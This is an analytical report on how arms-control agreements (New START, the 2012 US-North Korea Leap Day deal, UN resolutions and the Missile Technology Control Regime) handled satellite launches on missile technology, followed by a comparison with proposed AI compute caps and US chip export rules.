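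A party could encrypt everything on a flight that it did not intend to offer, so it could launch a satellite on an ICBM without the other side being able to read any of the signals. Even on a flight it did offer, it could encrypt the payload's signals. Unlike START I's exemption, this one covers short research flights that never reach orbit, and the commentary gives atmospheric experiments and sensors as examples.

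The data could also arrive much later. START I required tapes within 65 days of a flight. Under New START, data from a launch on 1 January could arrive about 16 months afterwards, because the commission had until early March of the next year to meet, and the launching party then had 60 days after a decision to deliver the data.

Under the new system, each party chose which of its flights to share data on, so Russia could have offered a Dnepr flight, which would have told the Americans about an old missile instead of a newer one. The public sources don't show whether it did, and the Americans could have responded by agreeing to exchange data on fewer flights.

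New START's notices were closer to those under START I. A party had to announce each ICBM or SLBM launch in advance, with the date and launch area, but did not have to give an impact area for a launch into the upper atmosphere or space. It also had to report within five days when a missile had moved to another facility or when a launch had removed one from the count. But none of the treaty's notification forms required a space launcher's design, as Joint Statement 31 had under START I.

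New START made one improvement by giving every missile a unique identifying number that its owner could not change or reuse. The owner marked the number on the first stage and, if the missile was kept in a canister, on the outside of the canister as well. If Russia sent an SS-18 to a launch site and reported that it had flown, that number should never have appeared again. American inspectors could read the numbers at storage facilities but not at space launch facilities, which remained closed to inspection. The numbers were a useful check because the treaty let each party store any quantity of surplus missiles.

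### Baikonur and Dombarovsky under the new treaty

Kazakhstan had been a party to START I, but the only parties to New START were the United States and Russia, so Baikonur was now on foreign soil. Article IV(11) forbade the parties to base strategic arms abroad. The negotiators therefore treated "Leninsk", the old name of the town at Baikonur, as a test range that Russia did not have to declare. Russia had to report within five days when it had moved an ICBM there or back, and the missile remained listed at the Russian facility it had left. This duty applied only to foreign ranges from which a party had launched ICBMs while START I was in force, from December 1994 to December 2009, which in practice meant Baikonur.

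Russia insisted throughout the talks that it kept ownership and control of the missiles at Leninsk, the same condition the parties had set in 1995 for launches from foreign sites. The commentary discusses test launches from Leninsk and doesn't mention satellite launches there, but New START's definition of a launch covers any flight of an ICBM, so the notices should have applied to Dnepr as well. It is less clear how the silos at Leninsk counted. Silos at test ranges counted toward the limit of 800, but the parties took their totals from a database that did not list Leninsk, so Russia may have had some launch silos outside the limit.

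New START removed both obstacles that had complicated satellite launches from the active missile base at Dombarovsky. Its articles contain no 100-kilometre rule and no ban on overlap, and the treaty set no outer boundaries for missile bases. Russia could apparently have declared a single silo in the middle of the field as a space launch facility. Seven of Dnepr's ten launches from the base came after START I expired.

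Russia gained little by declaring a launch site. As the first table shows, a Dnepr in an ordinary silo took up one extra place under the limit of 700 for as long as the rocket stood there. The one disadvantage of leaving the silo in the base was that American inspectors could choose any deployed missile there and count the reentry vehicles under its nose cover, which they had no right to do at a declared launch site.

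### Were the looser rules a mistake?

The two presidents had asked for a simpler and cheaper verification system, and the preamble records this aim. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) described the new procedures for converting and eliminating weapons as "far less demanding" than the old ones.

Several of the dropped rules had also lost much of their purpose. START I's ban on reentry vehicles at launch sites protected the sharing of test data. Under New START a party could encrypt an ordinary flight from a test range, so it had little to gain from disguising a test as a space launch. The limit on missiles per site and the distance rule were partly meant to prevent silos from being reloaded in a war. By 2010 both sides considered rapid reloading unlikely, and they settled for an agreed statement that neither should pursue systems for it.

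New START is weaker in that its negotiators relaxed several protections at once. START I's rules supported each other, while New START relied mostly on the limit of 800, which did not cover open pads. A party could have built and declared any number of pads, and kept any number of missiles beside them, without affecting any of the treaty's totals. This seems acceptable mainly because a missile on a pad is exposed, slow to prepare, and visible to the other side's satellites. It also helped that Russia's satellite business was small and shrinking.

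New START left such questions to its commission, which had nearly the same powers as START I's. The commission could settle compliance questions and make changes to the Protocol that did not affect substantive rights. The parties kept its work confidential, so it may have ruled on a space launcher without anyone outside knowing.

### Suspension and expiry

President Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Article XIV of the treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it does not provide for suspension. Russia's foreign ministry said that Russia would stay within the numerical limits and keep giving notice of its missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Later that year the United States stopped sending Russia most of the notices required by New START and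 telemetry from its own missile launches, but it too kept giving notice of launches under the 1988 agreement.

This changed little for satellite launches at the time. Dnepr had stopped flying in 2015 and Rokot in 2019, so only the American Minotaurs remained. But both sides lost the inspections and regular data they had used to verify the limits, so neither could use the identifiers to check that a missile reported as launched was really gone.

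Article XIV allowed no second extension. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in force. The Protocol, the definition of a space launch facility and the first-stage rule lapsed with it.

A promise to respect the old limits would restore only part of this. The limit of 800 makes sense only under New START's counting rules, so a government that promised to respect it would presumably still count the silos it uses to launch satellites. But it would not have to declare launch sites, report missile movements or let anyone check.

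### What still binds a launch today

The main duty left between the two countries is to notify each other of launches. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement on 31 May 1988, three years before START I. It requires at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an ICBM or SLBM.

The 1988 agreement does not depend on either START treaty. According to the commentary on New START, that treaty did not cover the Trident I, a retired U.S. submarine missile, but the United States still had to announce any launch of one under the 1988 agreement. The parties also used a single form for notices under both New START and the 1988 agreement. The form provided for space launches, so they evidently thought the 1988 duty to give notice covered satellite launches on ICBMs.

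It is now less clear which launches the duty to give notice covers. START I's commission made the rule that a rocket with an ICBM's first stage counts as that ICBM, and neither that rule nor New START's definitions still apply. If Russia flies Rokot-M, which puts a new upper stage on the SS-19's two stages, it could argue that the rocket is not an ICBM. It would have little reason to do so, because giving notice takes almost no effort and lowers the risk of a false alarm.

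The Outer Space Treaty still bars Russia and the United States from putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and American law still keeps surplus U.S. missiles off the commercial market. Export-control arrangements and voluntary codes on missiles also apply to some launches. But the limits from the two START treaties have ended. Both countries may now build any number of launch silos, put them next to missile bases, fill them with converted missiles and encrypt every signal. They may also fly a missile with a reentry vehicle from a satellite launch site, as long as they announce the launch a day ahead.

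## What happens when an agreement leaves satellite launches undefined?

Both START treaties had provisions on space launches, and each had a commission for cases the text did not fit. The understanding that the United States and North Korea announced on 29 February 2012, known as the Leap Day deal, had neither. It covered "long-range missile launches", and the two governments disagreed about whether these included satellite launches. The deal collapsed within seven weeks.

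### Two statements and no common text

American and North Korean diplomats met in New York in July 2011 and in Geneva that October. The talks continued after the North Korean leader Kim Jong Il died in December, and the delegations met again in Beijing on 23 and 24 February 2012. They drafted no agreed statement there, as the missile specialist Jeffrey Lewis pointed out in *Rockets and the Leap Day Deal* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). Each government published its own version five days later.

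The U.S. State Department's *US Statement on US-DPRK Bilateral Discussions* (2012) announced that North Korea (the DPRK) had agreed to a moratorium on long-range missile launches, nuclear tests and nuclear activities at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would return to monitor the halt in uranium enrichment and confirm that North Korea had disabled a reactor. The United States would complete the arrangements for 240,000 tonnes of food aid. North Korea's foreign ministry announced a moratorium on nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at Yongbyon "while productive dialogues continue", but did not mention the reactor.

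Neither statement contains the word "satellite," and neither government defined a long-range missile. In the briefings that Lewis quoted, reporters asked about the differences between the statements on plutonium and the reactor. The missile clause had nearly the same wording in both, so it looked settled.

The two governments had once used tighter wording. North Korea tried to launch a satellite in 1998, and the next year it promised a moratorium on missile launches. In a joint communiqué in 2000, this became a commitment covering long-range missile launches "of any kind", as Lewis noted in Arms Control Wonk's *Long Range Missiles Of Any Kind* (2012). Without the negotiating record, he couldn't prove that "of any kind" referred to satellites, but he thought it probably did. The moratorium held until July 2006, according to Wright's *North Korean Moratorium on Missile Flight Tests* (2012).

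### What the Americans had warned

American officials insisted that North Korea knew their position. In the Council of American Ambassadors' *North Korea's New Leadership Fails its First Diplomatic Test*, the American negotiator wrote that he had called any launch a deal breaker, including one that North Korea described as civilian. The Diplomat (2012) reported that Peter Lavoy, a senior Pentagon official, told a congressional committee the same. The warnings seem to have started early. An article from Brookings, an American research institute, describes a conversation three days before Kim Jong Il's death, in which a North Korean official defended his country's "sovereign right" to such launches. By then the Obama administration had told North Korea that a launch would violate the understandings under discussion.

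North Korea replied that it had been equally clear. Its foreign ministry said its negotiators had stated in all three rounds of talks that a moratorium on missiles did not cover satellites. The two accounts are compatible, and both are probably true. Lewis objected that telling the other side something is different from getting its agreement, and he had yet to hear an American official claim that North Korea had accepted the American view.

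A 2012 essay for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, reached the same conclusion despite being much more hostile to North Korea. It called the distinction between satellite launches and missile tests "substantively silly" but found no evidence that North Korea had given it up. It also showed that a launch was foreseeable. North Korea had largely finished a big new launch site by 2009, and in November 2011 its state news agency, KCNA, twice proclaimed the country's right to go into space.

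If the Americans had asked for the words "of any kind" in Beijing, they would have exposed the disagreement. North Korea might have refused, and there might have been no deal, but the United States would have found this out before it promised anything.

### The launch

On 16 March, sixteen days after the two statements, North Korea announced it would launch an Earth observation satellite between 12 and 16 April to mark the centenary of its founder Kim Il Sung's birth. KCNA's *DPRK to Launch Application Satellite* (2012) gave the launch site, the southward direction and the rocket's name, Unha-3. North Korea also invited foreign journalists and experts, including some from NASA, to watch.

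The United States responded before dawn. At a briefing later that day, reproduced by ENEWSPF (2012), State Department spokeswoman Victoria Nuland said a launch would abrogate the agreement. A reporter asked why the department's statement had referred to a missile launch when she was now talking about a satellite. Nuland called this "a matter of semantics" because launching a satellite requires missile technology. She also said it made little sense for IAEA inspectors to travel yet, and that she could hardly imagine food aid going ahead after a launch. Another reporter asked why the United States would not go on with the inspections anyway, and she conceded that this was a good point.

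By the end of March the United States had suspended the food aid. The rocket lifted off on 13 April and failed after a few minutes. The UN Security Council condemned the launch three days later, and on 17 April North Korea declared that it was no longer bound by the deal because of American "hostile acts", according to North Korea Tech's *DPRK promises more satellite launches* (2012). North Korea put a satellite into orbit in December and tested a nuclear weapon in February 2013.

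Both statements had included a halt in enrichment and a plan for inspectors to monitor it, but the dispute over satellites ended these too. It also ended a separate plan to recover the remains of American soldiers from the Korean War.

### Was the launch lawful?

North Korea made one argument about the deal and another about international law. In KCNA's *U.S. Should Not Apply Double Standards to DPRK's Satellite Launch* (2012), a foreign ministry spokesman pointed out that the February wording covered missile launches but did not mention satellite launches or launches with ballistic missile technology, which he attributed to North Korea's position in the talks. This reading of the text is convenient for North Korea, but it is reasonable. The Security Council had used the broader phrase about ballistic missile technology in 2009, so both governments knew it was available.

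North Korea's second argument was that every state has a right to use space for peaceful purposes. It had joined the Outer Space Treaty in 2009, and Article I of the treaty leaves space free for all states to explore and use. The foreign ministry claimed that this right took precedence over the Council's resolutions. The United States replied that resolutions 1718 and 1874 clearly prohibited the launch whatever the rocket carried.

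The United States had the stronger case in this second argument. The UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Security Council's decisions and gives their Charter obligations precedence over other treaties. The wording of the Council's *Resolution 1874* (2009) still left some room for dispute, because the paragraph on any launch using ballistic missile technology only "demands", while the next one "decides" that North Korea shall suspend its ballistic missile programme. The Council later addressed the claim about space directly in the preamble of *Resolution 2087* (2013), which recognises the freedom of all states to use space but makes it subject to the Council's restrictions.

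The charge of double standards had some basis, because the United States and Russia had both launched satellites on converted ICBMs. But they had little left to learn from such flights. North Korea had not yet shown that it had a working long-range rocket, and many observers believed its satellite launches of 1998 and 2009 had failed at least in part. Because it still needed test flights, a moratorium on them could cap its missile capability, as Wright argued, and American early-warning satellites could easily verify compliance. Lewis therefore thought a moratorium that exempted space launches would be pointless.

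Inspecting the satellite would not have helped, because the concern was the rocket stages beneath it. Still, a satellite launch does not test a reentry vehicle, so the Hudson essay went too far in suggesting that one success could mean North Korea was able to threaten the United States with nuclear attack.

### A ban on any launch

In October 2006, Security Council resolution 1718 demanded that North Korea not launch a ballistic missile. When North Korea launched a rocket in April 2009 and called it a satellite launch, the Council said this breached the resolution. In June, after North Korea conducted a nuclear test, the Council extended its demand to "any launch using ballistic missile technology", which made the purpose of a launch irrelevant. The Council didn't define the technology, but practically every rocket that can reach orbit uses it.

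The ban made it much easier to agree on what counted as a breach. According to Security Council Report's *Council Meeting on DPRK Rocket Launch* (2012), Council members already generally agreed that North Korea had violated the resolutions before they responded to its April 2012 launch. The Council's statement, which all members including China and Russia had to accept, covered any such launch "even if characterized as a satellite launch".

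The ban did not stop North Korea's launches. In November 2016, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon counted at least 25 launches using ballistic missile technology since January, according to *Security Council Strengthens Sanctions on Democratic Republic of Korea* (2016). There might have been more without the ban and its sanctions, but nobody can observe that.

Under the Security Council's resolutions, North Korea could not lawfully launch even a weather satellite on its own rocket. In 2013 the Council froze the assets of the country's space committee and imposed a travel ban on the head of its satellite control centre. The launch ban also left diplomats with less to offer. Lewis suggested that the deal might have worked if North Korea had launched its satellite first and begun the moratorium afterwards, but the United States could not have approved even one launch without contradicting the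 resolutions.

### One export category for missiles and launchers

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among exporting countries, dates from 1987 and now has 35 members, which apply common guidelines through their own export laws. Category I, the most strictly controlled group of items, includes any complete rocket that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres, whether it is a ballistic missile, a space launcher or a sounding rocket (a research rocket that flies up and comes back down). The founders chose 500 kilograms as roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres as a distance that would matter in a small region.

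Almost any useful satellite launcher is above this threshold. Leaving out air drag and the curve of the Earth, the lowest speed that carries an object a distance $R$ is

$$v = \sqrt{gR} = \sqrt{9.81 \times 300{,}000} \approx 1{,}700 \text{ m/s}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. This is less than a quarter of the speed of a satellite in low orbit. With the solid-propellant exhaust speed used earlier, a rocket has to burn about 45 percent of its starting weight to reach it. A launcher designed to put 200 kilograms into orbit can therefore usually throw a much heavier load 300 kilometres. The regime takes this trade-off into account, so a seller can't escape Category I by advertising a rocket with a light payload.

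Unlike START I, the regime classifies rockets by capability rather than history, so Pegasus, which START I left out, falls well within Category I.

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime are supposed to apply a strong presumption of denial to Category I exports, whatever the buyer's purpose, and they do not export production facilities for these items. Under the guidelines, the regime is not meant to impede national space programmes, as long as these could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. That condition is hard for a launcher programme to meet. Members may still build and launch their own rockets, and they may sell a launch to a foreign customer without handing over the rocket.

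India's space programme was among those harmed. In 1991 it ordered upper-stage engines that burn liquid hydrogen, and the technology to make them, from the Soviet organisation Glavkosmos. The United States objected under the regime and imposed sanctions on both sides in 1992. The following year Russia agreed to deliver finished engines without the technology, and India did not successfully fly its own liquid-hydrogen engine until 2014. The security gain is doubtful, because liquid hydrogen boils away and is poorly suited to missiles. The regime has probably slowed other buyers who did want missiles, but there is little public record of refused and abandoned sales. It could not stop North Korea from building its own rockets.

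### How the approaches compare

| Arrangement | Satellite launches | Main cost | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap Day deal, 2012 | Not mentioned; North Korea claimed permission | Loss of the enrichment halt, inspections and food aid | No lasting restraint on launches |
| Security Council resolutions | Banned for North Korea | No lawful launches on its own rockets; sanctions on its space bodies | Little dispute in the Council over breaches, but launches continued |
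| START I | Permitted within numerical limits | Years of detailed negotiation | Few working launchers at launch sites |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | No limit on a country's own launches; exports restricted | Delays for civilian buyers | Fewer transfers, by an unknown amount |

START I did not explicitly permit satellite launches either, but its limits implied that they were allowed. The Leap Day statements contained no such limits and created no body where the two governments could have settled their disagreement before a rocket was on the pad.

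START I has the best record of the arrangements that dealt with launches themselves, but the countries involved differed as much as the rules did. The United States and the Soviet Union had proven missiles, thousands of warheads each and a shared interest in keeping the treaty. Allowing North Korea a fixed number of launches, even one a year, would have given its missile engineers the flights they needed. The broken deal with North Korea shows that an undefined term can bring down an agreement. Clearer wording might not have saved this one, though, because North Korea was already ignoring a resolution whose meaning it understood.

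The Hudson essay mentioned that China could have offered to launch the satellite on a Chinese rocket, an option none of these rules provided. North Korea would have had its satellite in orbit for the anniversary without its engineers learning anything about their own rocket.

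## What computing power would AI agreements exempt?

At the start of December 2026, no agreement between governments capped AI training, so exemptions for civilian computing power existed only in draft treaties, bills, and export rules that restrict who can buy or rent chips. The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI wants governments to prevent superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, until developers can build it safely.

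### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the arithmetic operations in each training run and track chips.

| Operations in the training run | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ | Free, with no report or approval |
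| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, and only methods on an approved list |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Banned |
| Above $10^{23}$, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

The ban would start below the computing power used to train the most advanced models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about $3\times10^{24}$ operations to train, and 50 to 100 models had passed $10^{24}$ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, since developers have released many of them and nobody could recall the copies, but could retrain them only lightly.

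The draft measures chips against the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A country would have to declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or more than their 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The memory threshold makes it harder to spread a banned run over many small sites. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a job together. Another version of the definitions, *Article II* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has only the computing threshold.

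Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would be over the limit, and so would every supercomputer, whatever it calculates. Each country would have 120 days to bring its clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register with locations and serial numbers, which it would update at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, but some with small clusters would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

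Article V(2) leaves smaller holdings outside the declared facilities. Their owners may not combine or network them into a cluster above the limit, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for banned training. The figure of 16 fits the training limits. With 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about $1.6\times10^{16}$ operations a second, so

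$$\frac{10^{22}}{1.6\times10^{16}} \approx 6.3\times10^{5}\text{ seconds} \approx 7\text{ days}$$

and a run a hundred times larger takes two years. An exempt owner could use up the free allowance in a week but would need two years of continuous running to reach the ban.

Large civilian data centres could keep operating, but with inspectors on site. They could run existing models such as the current versions of ChatGPT for customers, and do computing unrelated to AI. The coalition's technical body could install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared jobs. It could also limit the speed of the links between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster links than inference. If the body could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

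Article IV(4) also exempts some runs by purpose. The technical body may authorise runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else that its director considers safe. Such a run could even exceed $10^{24}$ operations if supervised. The United States and China could each veto the decision.

Scher and colleagues cite START I's treatment of space launch sites as a precedent for keeping AI chips away from other computers. They write that Article III forbade ICBMs to share a location with space launch facilities, but the rule was in Article IV, and it separated launch sites from missile bases, not from missiles. A closer parallel is the draft's rule that a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction, much as a missile's first stage stayed accountable until it was launched or eliminated.

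### Other proposals for caps and pauses

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti co-wrote, proposed a worldwide limit before the MIRI draft did. Its main provision bans the development of AI systems above a set amount of computing power.

Members of the US Congress have proposed a higher threshold than MIRI's. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would make developers submit to testing by the Department of Energy or pay at least a million dollars a day. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill covers only systems that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. It would not cap computing power, so developers below the threshold would be exempt only from testing.

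Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further on 23 September 2026, with a bill that would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The pause would apply to systems trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2026). The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines by what a system can do. The definition includes any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). A system trained with too few operations to fall under the pause could therefore still be banned.

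These texts would treat DeepSeek-V3 very differently. MIRI's draft would have banned its training, while the Sanders bill's pause would not have applied to it. The training used about a thirtieth of the operations that would bring a system under the 2025 bill.

Members of both parties introduced the Frontier Act in July 2026. It would require audits based on the size of a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk".

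None of these bills was close to becoming law. The Sanders bill was still in committee after the November elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Its sponsors will have to introduce it again in January 2027, and President Trump remains opposed to broad regulation. The Sanders bill would, however, direct US policy towards international agreements, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

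Governments have agreed on much less. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The passages from both governments' texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) contain no limit on chips or training. On 15 November the State Department announced a declaration by the United States and nine partners, including Japan, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. It concerns secure supply chains and joint action against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Four days later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement included this.

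### What export rules leave free

Of the rules now in force, American export controls come closest to a law that sorts AI chips into restricted and unrestricted, though they don't cap training. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and rewrote the rules a year later.

The 2022 controls relied partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. In October 2023 BIS replaced this test with one based on performance density, or computing performance per unit of chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Exporters also had to notify BIS before selling certain "gray zone" chips that stayed just under the thresholds.

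The US Bureau of Industry and Security measures a chip's performance as total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. Nvidia's H100 scores 15,824. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricts chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance per unit of chip area is high enough. Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres are exempt below 4,800, which covers nearly all gaming hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the fastest gaming card of its day, scored about 5,300, so it was not exempt, and Nvidia then produced a slightly slower version for China.

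Selling a chip for inference does not exempt it, because the thresholds apply regardless of the buyer's intended use. Nvidia's H20, a reduced-performance chip for the Chinese market, is well suited to inference because its memory is fast. It stayed under the thresholds, but in April 2025 the US government required a licence for it. By November 2026 the government was allowing some sales of the more powerful H200 to China under licence. After the Shenzhen summit, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

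The widest set of exemptions never took effect. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to the whole world. It exempted certain allied countries and low-volume orders such as those from universities and research organisations, as Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the provisions removed with it, including the licence exception for small orders, a scheme for approved data centres and a control on exporting the parameters of AI models.

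BIS put nothing in its place for eighteen months, and Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips appeared free to rent them in other countries. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. Much like "long-range missile launches" in the Leap Day deal, that phrase did not settle the important case, which was rented computing. BIS now maintains that the rule always covered it, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports with some disbelief.

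The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company from a restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The restricted countries are those under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, plus Macau. In H100s the line is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824} \approx 758$$

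and up to that amount the company may rent without triggering the requirement. Sites that share work count together. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips that are already installed can also come to need authorisation if the data centre starts using them for such a customer. This is unusual for an export rule, which normally applies when goods move. WilmerHale's lawyers note that BIS had itself supported a bill to give it such powers, so a court might doubt that it already had them.

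The new rule's licence requirement does not cover "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS will review applications case by case, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

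### Five tests for an exemption

The drafts, bills and export rules use five tests between them. The MIRI draft and the American rule of November 2026 each combine several.

| Test | Where it appears | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Small quantity | MIRI draft | Holdings up to 16 H100s |
| | US rule of November 2026 | Up to about 758 H100s for a restricted customer |
| | AI Diffusion Rule, rescinded | Low-volume orders |
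| Chip design | US rule of October 2023 | Slower chips, and most chips not meant for data centres |
| Declared purpose | MIRI draft | Authorised runs for medicine, self-driving and safety tests |
| | US rule of November 2026 | Commercial recommender systems |
| Kind of owner | US rule of November 2026 | US companies in five countries, if they report |
| | Frontier Act, a bill | Companies with less revenue and fewer resources, from some duties |
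| Operations in one training run | MIRI draft | Runs up to $10^{22}$ |
| | Sanders bill | Runs up to $10^{25}$, from the pause |
| | Bill of 2025 | Systems up to $10^{26}$, from the tests |

Scher and colleagues defend an exemption by quantity on practical grounds. Few individuals own more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a few old games consoles would not put anyone over that limit by accident. MIRI's *Summary* puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so a household would need roughly 50 to 160 such computers to reach the limit. The exemption also partly reflects what inspectors could hope to enforce, because small holdings are hard to find. According to the draft's commentary, intelligence services would probably locate data centres with 10,000 chips, but might not find those with 1,000 and would have real difficulty below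 100.

The American allowance is almost fifty times larger. At the speeds assumed earlier, 758 H100s would reach the $10^{24}$ operations that MIRI would ban in about 15 days. The allowances differ because BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power on a large scale, while MIRI wants to stop anyone from training a more capable general model.

A test based on chip design suits export controls because hardware is easier to check at a border than a buyer's plans. BIS gave a narrower reason for changing the measure in 2023, which was to close loopholes and make the controls last. MIRI's draft uses total capacity instead because MIRI sees no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. MIRI does think factory inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large, fast memory and their special circuits for multiplying matrices.

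The argument for exempting declared purposes is that some uses bring benefits without leading towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want "safe, application-specific" AI to continue, and accept that this requires inspectors and an approval body. The sources on the American rule give no reason for exempting recommender systems. A data centre could rely on that exemption only if it knew what its customer was running.

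Tests by owner reflect their writers' aims. According to Katten, the American rule is meant primarily to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting American-based computing power in third countries. It therefore depends on who the direct customer's ultimate parent company is. The Frontier Act's use of revenue would presumably spare small firms the cost of audits. Under MIRI's draft, only countries that joined could own or operate large numbers of AI chips, which MIRI hopes would persuade countries to join.

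Scher and colleagues propose limiting the number of operations in a training run, though they would rather limit what a model can do. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, whereas operations are fairly easy to define and count. They add that a numerical limit prevents disputes over wording, and they cite START I's limits as precedent.

The difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to train the same model with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year. If that went on, the exemption for chips would have to shrink at the same rate:

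$$16 \;\rightarrow\; 5.3 \;\rightarrow\; 1.8 \;\rightarrow\; 0.6 \text{ H100s}$$

After three years, the exemption limit would be about two to six ordinary household computers. This is why the draft also bans research that would make training more efficient. Without that ban, either the cap would weaken every year or the exemption would eventually disappear.

### The case for broad access, in its holders' words

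Nvidia made the best-known commercial argument against the AI Diffusion Rule when it appeared. Its vice president for government affairs called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and wrote that "America wins through innovation, competition and by sharing our technologies with the world". Nvidia had an interest in opposing the rule because it sells the chips, but its complaint about bureaucracy still matters for any exemption that depends on licences, because a university or small company has fewer people to handle the paperwork.

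Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who issued that rule, also claimed to be protecting access. She said the United States would "continue to broadly share the benefits with partner countries" while keeping the most advanced technology from its adversaries. Trump has gone further, telling the audience at the Shenzhen summit's host conference that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, although he also called for care. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and objected to exclusive groups of countries. Neither government has turned these positions into a rule on which chips should be exempt.

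MIRI accepts a halt that could last decades, but its draft would still let factories make AI chips under supervision "due to the large benefits their use might bring". MIRI considered a stricter plan to decommission existing chips, which would give other countries perhaps a decade to respond to a violation, but chose the looser one to keep today's models in use. It doubts that anyone could monitor people's own computers, and writes that "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so".

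## Is civilian computing power like a converted missile?

The MIRI draft, the bills in Congress and the American export rules would each leave unrestricted some chips that could help train a large model. The Dnepr space launcher was a similar case, because it was an SS-18 missile without warheads. START I counted the first stage of such rockets as a missile, limited the sites a party could launch them from, and banned launches with reentry vehicles from those sites. Each of these rules has a rough counterpart in AI.

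| START I | AI agreement | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | AI chip | Does most of the work in both the permitted and the forbidden use |
| Space launch facility | Data centre | The place where an owner can put the hardware to use |
| Reentry vehicle | Training run above the cap | What the agreement forbids |

The chip resembles a missile's first stage quite closely. The resemblance between a data centre and a launch site is weaker. A training run and a reentry vehicle are both forbidden but otherwise have little in common.

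### The chip and the first stage

DeepSeek serves its customers and trains its models on the same kind of hardware. In a 2025 account of its service, reprinted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the company said that all its inference ran on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and used the same number formats as training. The service ran on all the available servers during the day. At night, when demand fell, DeepSeek moved some of them to research and training. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, similarly schedules training around peak hours to save money.

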